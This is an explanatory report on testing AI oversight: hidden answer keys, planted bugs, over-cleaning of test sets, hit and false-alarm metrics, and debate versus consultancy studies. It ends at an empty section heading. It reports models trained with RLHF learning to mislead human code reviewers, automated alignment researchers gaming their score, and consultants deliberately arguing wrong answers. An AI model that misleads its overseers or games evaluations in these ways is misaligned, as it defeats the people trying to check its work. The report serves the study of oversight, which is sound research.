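# Testing AI oversight with hidden, checkable answers: planted errors and the risk of over-cleaning

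## Why tests of oversight need answers that are hidden and checkable

AI oversight means judging what an AI system has produced or done, such as by reading its code, checking its proofs or going through the log of its actions. The overseer is the person or model that does the judging. To test how well an overseer judges, an evaluator hands over pieces of work, some sound and some flawed, and compares the overseer's verdicts with an answer key that the overseer has not seen. Most research of this kind belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

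*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and argues that sheer volume could overwhelm human review long before AI output passes beyond what experts can understand. A company might respond by giving its reviewers help, such as a second model that criticises the code. If the reviewers then approve more code, with more confidence, the help may have worked, or it may merely have made bad code look good. Nobody can tell whether this method of oversight succeeded unless they can tell whether the code is right.

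Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, could tell whether a model's programs had improved or only won more approval, because they had the correct answers. They took a small language model that writes programs and trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people, or a stand-in for them, approve of. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run it on their own test cases. Their approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, which would have looked like an improvement on its own. But correctness, which the researchers measured with an average of 34 tests per problem, barely changed, and the students' error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

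The training reward in that experiment was crude, since it only required a program to pass the two simplest tests. But the students also wrote only a couple of simple tests per program, and the reward matched their verdicts almost as well as their verdicts matched each other.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental way around this difficulty, called sandwiching. In her example, the experiment would test whether people without clinical training can get a large language model such as GPT-3 to give only appropriate medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated or debunked research and uninformed talk from social media, so its answers are not reliable by default.

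The experiment involves non-experts, a model and experts, and it gets its name because the model's ability lies between those of the other two. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack knowledge they would need to do it alone or to check the model's attempt. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably apply it as people want. The experts, here clinicians, could judge the advice properly, but they take no part until the end, when they score the result. Bowman and colleagues' rule is that the non-experts may not use any expert input before then, including anything experts have already written. In the medical case, they may not consult the medical literature.

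The rule is strict because the non-experts stand in for everyone who will one day have to judge a model that no expert can check. If a clinician gives them a hint, the experiment measures the effect of the hint instead of the method. Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model or how they question it until they are convinced that its advice is good. They might ask the same question in many forms and accept only answers that stay the same and rest on consistent evidence. The clinicians then check whether the answers were consistently right or consistently wrong. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method reliable enough that the inner loop produces the right answers on the first attempt, without clinicians to check them.

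The natural standard for comparison is what the model does under expert supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the protocol to software. A user who cannot fully specify a product, or check the result, tries to steer a model towards a requirements document that matches what the user wants. The gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision then measures how well the method works.

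Because experts are expensive, Bowman and colleagues allowed a relaxed version of the test in which stored correct answers take the experts' place. They used this version in their own experiment on exam and reading questions. It is much cheaper to run, but a stored answer cannot show how well the model would have done under the best human supervision.

Sandwiching also needs someone more capable than the model at the task, and for some tasks there may soon be nobody. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) partly addresses this by using narrow specialists. A specialist who cannot say which answer is right can often say that a particular one is definitely wrong, and with enough of these exclusions the evaluator can estimate a system's accuracy. The exclusions must still be correct, however, and the supporting experiments ran on popular benchmarks, where answers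 already exist. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) acknowledge that a method may do well in experiments like theirs only because ground truth is available. Success on checkable tasks is evidence about uncheckable ones, but its strength depends on how similar the two are.

### What a test item has to satisfy

A usable test item must resemble the work of interest and have an answer that the overseer cannot look up but the evaluator can establish later. The overseer may still work out the answer, for example by running a program to find its bug. Remembering the bug from a web page counts as looking it up, and so does a model's recall of the bug from its training data.

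The First Proof project shows how hard it is to have all of this at once. It tests systems that write proofs, not overseers, but its organisers had to build the same kind of item. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten mathematical questions that had come up in their own research, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time so nobody could look them up. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) recounts that the public had a week to try the problems before the organisers released their solutions.

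Having a correct solution does not always make it easy to check someone else's attempt. A model may prove the statement by a different route from the organisers', and then a mathematician has to read the whole proof. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February 2026 and at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. By 20 February, after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed that proof as incorrect. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid names the difficulty of checking as one of the lessons of the round, and the magazine reports that experts still disagreed about one of Google's proofs. The organisers planned to hire anonymous mathematicians as reviewers for the second round.

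In code the same demands pull against each other on a much smaller scale. Take this function, which works out how many pages a list of search results fills:

```python
def last_page(n_items, per_page):
    """Return the number of the last page, counting from 1."""
    return n_items // per_page + 1
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. At 20 items to a page, the function correctly returns 3 for 41 items, but it also returns 3 for 40 items, which fill only 2 pages.

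An evaluator who wants to use this function as a flawed item can hold back a test that calls it with 40 and 20 and expects 2. But the function also returns 1 for an empty list, and the description leaves open whether an empty list has one page or none. An overseer who objects to that may have a point, and the answer key doesn't cover it. The evaluator can resolve the dispute by adding to the description that an exact multiple must not produce an extra page and that an empty list has one page. The key is then indisputable, but the description now points the overseer to the bug. This is a small example of over-cleaning, which means removing so much difficulty that an error becomes easier to find than it would be in real work.

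Making a test more realistic can make its answer harder to check or hide. In a working program, this function would be one of thousands, and another function would call it. If the caller passes the position of the last item, counting from 0, then for 40 items it passes 39, the function returns 2, and the code works despite the misleading name of its input. The evaluator has to read the callers to know whether there is a bug. Testing the function on its own removes that uncertainty but leaves the overseer only three lines to search. Taking it from a public project provides real surrounding code, but the fix may also be public, and a model may have seen it in training. Private code hides the answer better, but fewer outsiders can check the answer key.

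### Where hidden answers come from

Evaluators have several sources of hidden ground truth:

- A recorded insertion: the evaluator takes work that appears sound, plants an error in it, and writes down what changed and where.
- A withheld test suite: the evaluator runs the program on tests that the overseer never saw.
- Expert annotation: people with more skill or more time than the overseer judge the item, as when three to five readers without a time limit settled each answer in QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages.
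- Withheld text: the overseer sees only part of a document, while the evaluator's answers rest on the whole.
- A later correction: somebody finds a natural error, one that arose in ordinary work, and the evaluator goes back to the version from before the fix.
- A check of the final state: after an AI agent has finished, a script inspects the files or database it left behind, whatever the agent reported about them.

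None of these gives complete knowledge of an item. The record of an insertion identifies the planted error with certainty, but not any errors that were there before. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought of, which matters more when a model has trained against tests. Wen and colleagues found that their model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the human reviewers had devised.

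### How to score the overseer

Even with an answer key, the share of a judge's verdicts that are correct doesn't show whether any oversight took place. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately useless method they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would also be right more than 90% of the time.

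It is better to score flawed and sound items separately. Suppose an overseer, working with some oversight method, judges 20 of each:

| | Overseer flags it | Overseer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound items | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags, here 14/20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer flags, here 5/20, or 25%. Both rates are needed, because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 100%. The trusting judge has 0% on both. The prevalence, or share of items that are flawed, is 50% in the table but may be very different in real use.

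Wen and colleagues use "false positive" to mean that a person approved wrong work, which this report calls a miss. In one of their experiments on QuALITY, the miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF. If every answer that was not approved counts as flagged, the hit rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%.

An overseer can score a hit by luck, without noticing the flaw, as when someone flags `last_page` because it does not guard against negative numbers. Identification is a stricter measure because it requires the overseer to name the actual error. If the overseer did so for 9 of the 14 flags in the table, the identification rate is 9/20, or 45%.

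Uplift is the overseer's score with the method minus the score without it, and it depends a good deal on which score is used. Suppose the same overseer, without the method, had flagged 11 of the flawed items and 2 of the sound ones. The method then raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by 15 points, from 55% to 70% and from 10% to 25%. The overseer gave 29 correct verdicts out of 40 both times. On these numbers, the overseer flagged more items with the method but was no better at telling flawed work from sound.

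For methods in which a model argues for an answer before a judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to score the incentive instead of the verdict. Their agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the model argue for that. The two need not add up to 1, since they come from separate runs. With 0.8 and 0.6 the difference is about 0.29 (in natural logarithms), so honesty pays, if not by much. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. This measure needs an answer key as much as the others do, because the experimenters must know which answer is false before they can tell a model to defend it.

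Some overseers rate how suspicious an item is instead of answering yes or no. The usual measure for them is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random flawed item gets a higher suspicion rating than a random sound one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. The 20 flawed and 20 sound items in the table above make 400 pairs. The overseer flagged only the flawed item in 210 pairs and gave both items the same verdict in 160, so the AUROC is (210 + 160/2)/400, or 72.5%. The unaided verdicts also give 72.5%. AUROC is convenient for comparing automatic detectors because it does not depend on how suspicious an overseer must be before raising a flag.

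How well an oversight method scores depends on which flaws are in the test. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This method had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the misleading errors produced by ordinary RLHF.

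## How tidying a task can change what it measures

Of the two rules that the evaluator added to the description of `last_page`, only the one about empty lists repaired the answer key, because it settled a real ambiguity. The rule about exact multiples was over-cleaning. Nobody could reasonably claim that 40 items at 20 to a page fill three pages, so the rule's only effect was to show the overseer where to look.

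Label repair means correcting or removing an item whose hidden answer is wrong or undetermined. An evaluator may well repair labels and over-clean in the same pass. Both make the test look better because annotators agree more often afterwards.

The evaluator has to fix errors in the key, because an overseer who understands a correct program loses a point if the key lists it as flawed. But the evaluator can often fix the key without changing what the overseer sees. For the empty list, the evaluator could leave the description vague and ignore any objection on that point when scoring.

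Over-cleaning is harder to notice, since there is usually a good reason for each step.

### Dropping the items people disagree about

Suppose three experts independently check each flawed item, and the evaluator keeps only the items that all three flag. An error that each expert has a 90% chance of spotting is kept about 73% of the time, and one that each has a 50% chance of spotting is kept 12.5% of the time. If the collection started with equal numbers of both, the easy errors now outnumber the hard ones by almost six to one, even though every label was correct before the filtering.

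Experts also disagree when an item doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer, and removing such an item is a legitimate repair. To distinguish these items from hard ones, the evaluator can give the experts more time, more context and each other's reasons. An item they then agree on was just hard and should stay. If they still disagree, the item probably has no correct answer to put in the key.

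A unanimity rule is also likely to remove items on which the natural first impression is wrong, and these are important for testing oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends testing whether extra time or computation helps or harms a judge whose initial belief is incorrect, which researchers can't do with items that everybody gets right at first.

Even items with no right answer have some use in a test, because real work contains them and a good overseer should notice them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways of getting true answers from a language model without correct labels for the task. They mixed solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling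 scores to the politics. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones quite well, with an AUROC above 80%, but all of them were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. Without the political claims, the test would have shown only the good ranking.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, and some methods could distinguish the items by their source dataset. An evaluator can still copy the idea by keeping unanswerable items in a separate group and scoring whether the overseer withholds judgement on them.

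### Putting one flaw in one place

An error on a single line is easy to plant, and easy to score because the evaluator can check whether the overseer named that line. But many errors can't be located on a single line. For example, `last_page` could have two callers, one that passes the position of the last item and gets the right page, and another that passes the number of items and gets an extra page whenever the last page is full. An overseer has to read all three functions to see the problem, and could fairly blame either `last_page` or the second caller. The answer key would have to accept both descriptions, which gives an evaluator a reason to plant a simpler error.

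This choice favours some oversight methods over others. A method that gives each reviewer one function of a program can work well on single-line errors but miss the mismatch entirely.

Evaluators may also allow only one flaw per item, so that a flag has one clear meaning. This can lower or raise the score, depending on whether the evaluator counts finding any flaw or finding all of them. Suppose an item contains three flaws, and an overseer has an independent 40% chance of finding each. The overseer finds at least one flaw 78% of the time, but all three only 6% of the time. With one flaw per item, the hit rate is 40%, which underestimates how often the overseer would send the three-flaw item back and overestimates how often the work would be right afterwards.

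Real flaws can also interact, which a collection with one flaw per item cannot show. A reviewer who finds a conspicuous but trivial flaw may feel that the job is done and miss a serious one. Two errors can also cancel each other out until somebody fixes one of them.

### Removing clutter and innocent mistakes

Ordinary work is full of things that look wrong but don't matter, such as a misspelled comment, an unused variable or a command that fails once and then works. If the evaluator removes them, whatever still looks odd is probably the planted error. The overseer's hit rate rises and its false-alarm rate falls, even though its judgement hasn't improved. An overseer that reports everything unusual will do very well on such a test but may be useless on real code, where it would constantly flag harmless oddities.

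Some kinds of clutter affect results more than others. Canavan and colleagues gave their methods pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added an irrelevant feature to one at random. When the prompt indicated that some character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. In another experiment, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, and almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. They also varied how many of the training examples were correct, which is another way tidy datasets differ from real ones. These experiments tested automatic methods, so the sizes of the effects may not carry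 over to people. But they suggest that adding typing errors to a clean test will not make it realistic if the distractions in real work are more tempting.

How visible a flaw is affects whether people catch it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In some tasks, the code failed the task's checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In others, the code passed despite a defect, though participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of the 71 defects that the checks missed. This difference is partly due to the study's rules, because participants couldn't submit a task until its checks passed.

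The share of silent defects that participants resolved also varied widely, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so an evaluator who discarded a few awkward tasks after a pilot could change the average considerably. Asking pilot participants which tasks were tricky would not help, because participants were usually confident even when they failed. Of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, 34 had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

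An evaluator can look for excessive tidiness by checking whether a judge can tell test items from real work. Anthropic has done this with records from automated audits of coding agents. The more often the judge mistakes a test record for a real one, the higher that record's realism score. The comparison requires real records of a similar kind, which are hard to find. One set of real records came from a researcher's everyday coding, where less was at stake than in a typical audit, so the judge could guess that the more harmful situation was the test. A low score might then be unrelated to excessive tidiness.

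### What a sandwiching project needs

Some of the pressure to tidy comes from the requirements of a good experiment. A follow-up to Cotra's sandwiching proposal lists four of them:

- An aligned metric: expert judgement or some other ground truth that tells the researchers whether the method worked.
- A model that can do the task better than its labelers, who are the people supplying its training feedback. Researchers may have to create this gap by choosing labelers without the relevant expertise, or by limiting their time or what they can read.
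- Headroom: the obvious methods must leave room for improvement. They should also fall short mainly because the model is pursuing the wrong objective, and not because it lacks the ability. Ideally, a larger model would do no better.
- A plan of attack: a reasonably simple idea for how to do better.

The follow-up applies these criteria to an experiment in which a model reads a long document and its labelers see only short snippets of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). People who read the whole document can score the answers, so the experiment fully meets the criterion for a metric. Suitable questions are hard to find, though. If one snippet answers the question, oversight becomes too easy, because a labeler with that snippet knows as much as anyone. If the answer combines evidence from many parts of the document, the model itself may fail, leaving no superior ability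 to supervise.

The suggested plan has the same difficulty. One model would search the document for the best quotation, and a judge would check whether the quotation supports the answer. This could work well for questions that a single passage settles, but it may fail when one passage's relevance is clear only after reading another, or when a quotation misleads out of context. Researchers who kept only the single-passage questions would therefore remove many of the cases that could show the plan's weakness.

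The four criteria also steer researchers away from the kind of work that first motivated sandwiching. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* concentrated on "fuzzy" domains, where it isn't obvious how to draw out a model's full ability. An aligned metric is hardest to obtain in those domains.

### The bias can run either way

It is natural to expect a cleaned test to flatter an oversight method, but it can also do the opposite. Take an invented test with 100 flawed items. In 60 of them the flaw is local, meaning that the overseer can see it in one place. In the other 40 the overseer has to combine information from several places. A second model that comments on the work helps the overseer as follows:

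| | Hits without help | Hits with help | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 local flaws | 30 (50%) | 54 (90%) | 40 points |
| 40 spread flaws | 4 (10%) | 6 (15%) | 5 points |
| All 100 | 34 (34%) | 60 (60%) | 26 points |

If the evaluator removes the spread flaws because they are awkward to score, the measured uplift rises from 26 points to 40, even though every label is still correct and the overseer and assistant haven't changed.

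Now suppose instead that the overseer is already good at finding local flaws, and the assistant is good at connecting distant parts of the work. The assistant's help raises the hit rate from 85% to 90% on local flaws and from 10% to 50% on spread ones. Total hits rise from 55 to 74, an uplift of 19 points. On the cleaned set, which contains only local flaws, the uplift is just 5 points, and it could not have exceeded 15 because the overseer found 85% of those flaws alone.

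The uplift on the whole set is an average of the uplifts on its parts, weighted by their shares:

uplift = 0.6 × (uplift on local flaws) + 0.4 × (uplift on spread flaws).

Removing the spread flaws changes the weights to 1 and 0. The result then moves by 0.4 times the difference between the two uplifts, so it rises 14 points in the table and falls 14 points in the reversed case. If a method helps equally with both kinds of flaw, the cleaning does not change the result.

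Cleaning can also change which method scores higher. Suppose a rival assistant raises the hit rate of the overseer in the table from 50% to 60% on local flaws and from 10% to 70% on spread ones. Its uplift on the full set is 30 points, compared with 26 for the original assistant. On the cleaned set, its uplift is 10 points, compared with 40 for the original.

The full set may not match the mix of flaws in real use either. If only 20% of the flaws in real use were local, the assistant in the table would add 12 points, not 26. The evaluator usually doesn't know this share, so it is safer to publish the uplift for each type of flaw and let readers apply their own weights. Each type then needs enough items for a reliable estimate. The 5-point uplift on spread flaws in the table is only two items out of 40, which could easily be chance.

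### When the real task has no answer key

An evaluator can keep the difficult items only if someone can eventually determine the right answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can do this for some of the most important judgements. The paper examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which seeks to make AI systems behave as people intend. People would then use the results to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy.

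Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to supervise. Fuzzy tasks are worrying when human judgement about them is also systematically wrong.

One of their examples is deciding what an experiment implies about a future system. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they test honesty or study weaker models and then judge how far the results apply. Another example is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and fail together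 when it is false, the chance is one in ten. An overseer could check every paper, find no avoidable mistake, and still end up far too confident. This is an extreme spread flaw, since no single paper contains it.

Training makes the mismatch worse. When developers train a model to win human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't catch, as Wen and colleagues saw with programs. An evaluator who keeps only errors that everyone recognises is therefore keeping the kind that training tends to remove.

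Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that good performance on an easily supervised task will carry over to these judgements, and they point out that nobody can directly measure whether it has. They are mainly concerned with training agents on such tasks, but a test of overseers also relies on results from checkable tasks carrying over to uncheckable ones.

Anthropic's recent *Automated Alignment Researchers* illustrates the risk. The task was to find better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Instances of Claude, working on their own, reached 0.97 after five more days. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.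 Anthropic also reported that the automated researchers had gamed the score in unexpected ways, and concluded that the main difficulty was shifting towards designing evaluations that they could not overfit. In this case people could see that the result had not carried over, but if the task had depended on a judgement that nobody could check, the 0.97 might have been accepted.

Researchers disagree about how much alignment research is of this kind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the empirical part, which he considers similar to normal science, where people have a fairly good record of evaluating results. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*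 notes that some fuzzy work has effects that people can measure later. For instance, a document on company culture may affect profit, and an idea for making models more capable eventually shows up in benchmark scores. But researchers may have no safe way to get such feedback on work meant to prevent a catastrophe.

One reader who replied to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, works on verifying physical AI systems and thinks the uncheckable part is smaller than the paper suggests. The reader argues that engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many a test has covered, and turn each failure they find into an ordinary check, but concedes that this cannot establish whether the test is relevant to alignment. Another reply describes the pricing of structured credit before 2008. Analysts estimated correlations from a period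 when house prices only rose, so holding back some of that data for testing would not have revealed the problem.

Checkable tasks can still expose a method that fails. Canavan and colleagues used labels to test methods intended for situations without them, and no method performed reliably on any of their three challenges. They note that without an answer key, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage. Bowkis and colleagues themselves want more experiments with known answers. They suggest tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, and completed research problems whose results are too recent for a model to have learned. They also propose having one team use a model to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with help from AI agents.

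But a failure is informative only if the test contains the kind of flaw the method is good at finding. In the reversed example, an evaluator who saw a 5-point uplift on local flaws might well have abandoned an assistant that raised the hit rate on spread flaws from 10% to 50%.

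## Experiments in which non-experts answer questions with known answers

An evaluator can use the answer key from an existing exam instead of planting errors. Bowman and colleagues did so in 2022, in the first experiment based on Cotra's sandwiching proposal. They wanted to know whether careful people did badly on some tasks when working alone, and whether those people would do much better after talking to a model that was itself often wrong.

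The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful. One task used questions from MMLU, a benchmark that draws largely on practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. The other used QuALITY, where each question is about a story of roughly 5,000 words that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, while the model received the whole story. A separate group of five people did each task. Each person answered 100 four-option questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

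| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved examples first | 61.9% | not run |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
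| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The votes combine a group's answers, giving more weight to those given with more confidence. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the one for QuALITY comes from readers who had no time limit.

The model's help raised the average participant's score by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Participants with the model beat its best score by about 10 points on each task, which they could not have done by copying its answers. They worked out for themselves how to question the model, and learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and to reset the conversation between questions so that the model's earlier answers were no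 longer in its context.

The non-experts were still overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the assisted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

The scores for each task come from four participants, because the researchers excluded one person from each group of five. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and the model, so they were not the non-experts that sandwiching requires. Excluding them made the model look more helpful, though probably not by much. If neither had gained anything from using the model, the average gain across all five participants would still have been about 15 points on MMLU and 23 on QuALITY.

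Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which was a more serious departure from sandwiching. They could therefore learn which ways of questioning the model worked, whereas a real overseer would not get this feedback. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but they may still have learned something useful from the first few.

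### What stored answers gain and lose

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the original proposal in two ways. The first was to use a static model, which participants could talk to but not retrain or inspect. The researchers therefore used the answer key to score a person and a model working together, not the model alone as in Cotra's version. They consider success here nearly as strong as success in the full experiment, because the pair's answers could later be used to train the model.

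The second relaxation, using stored answers in place of experts, makes it easy to compare many methods on the same questions. But it removes some of the difficulty of real oversight, because multiple-choice options always include the right answer and the participant only has to recognise it. The true-or-false technique depends on having a list of candidate answers to test one by one, which someone who asks a model for medical advice doesn't get.

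Guessing also inflates the scores, and by an amount that depends on the format. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *n* options on the rest, the expected accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

Assisted participants scored 76.8% on QuALITY, which corresponds to a *k* of about 69%. With two options instead of four, participants with the same knowledge would score 84.5%. The later debate studies used two options, so their scores are higher than Bowman and colleagues' for the same amount of knowledge.

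### Hiding the passage from the judge

A time limit does not reliably make someone a non-expert, as the fast reader on QuALITY showed. The debate studies instead let the advisers read the story and withheld it from the judge.

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right to people who can't check its answers.

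Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. The stories were science fiction, so judges couldn't answer from general knowledge. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew these, at least, were real. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. On average, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story by the end of a debate.

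Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through data collection, so the participants differed slightly between the two conditions. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

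Michael and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence as log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who is 95% sure scores about −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds. The average was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, judges would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping at once, even though they picked the right answer about three times in four. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this, and confident mistakes explain much of the rest.

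Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from model debaters. Their debates ran for three rounds with a limit of 900 words in total, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model chose the most persuasive. Both human and model judges did best with debate:

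| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were. Model judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is encouraging for debate, because developers could train a model to persuade even when they don't know the right answers. But the result may depend on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

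A judge who has not seen the story lacks the facts, so any adviser who supplies true quotations is likely to help. The gain from 60% without an adviser to 88% with debate therefore combines the value of the quotations with the value of having two sides argue. Comparing debate with consultancy comes closer to isolating the value of having two sides, because consultants also had to quote from the story. For human judges, accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy.

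### What happens without a hidden passage

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each, with language models in every role. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five had no article to hide and covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science. One combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

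Debate beat consultancy on all kinds of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important to compare debate with the judge answering alone. In that comparison, the result depended on whether the task had a hidden article. On the three tasks that had one, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the five text tasks without one, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (*p* = 0.037) and made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone.

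On the tasks with a hidden article, all the judges did best when they received the article. So they could mostly do the task, and the experimenters had made them non-experts by withholding the article. A future overseer might have every document and still not understand the reasoning. The five text tasks are closer to that situation, and they offer much weaker support for debate.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Gemini's choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge who trusted it would do well. On those tasks, judges were more accurate overall with this kind of consultancy than with the corresponding form of debate, but they were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In debate they caught many more of the wrong choices and rejected somewhat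 more of the right ones. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have preferred consultancy, even though it was worse at catching errors.

More recently, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have argued that experiments built around debate do not generalise to other oversight methods, so they proposed a common score. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how the probability of successful oversight depends on the difference in capability between the overseer and a possibly misaligned model. Experiments that hide a story from the judge provide little evidence about this, because the judge could close the gap by reading the story.

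Using fiction also removes the prior opinions that real overseers have. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50%. Their result therefore doesn't show whether debate can correct a judge who starts out convinced of the wrong answer, which is the case *Confirmation bias* recommends testing.

### How the choice of questions shapes the result

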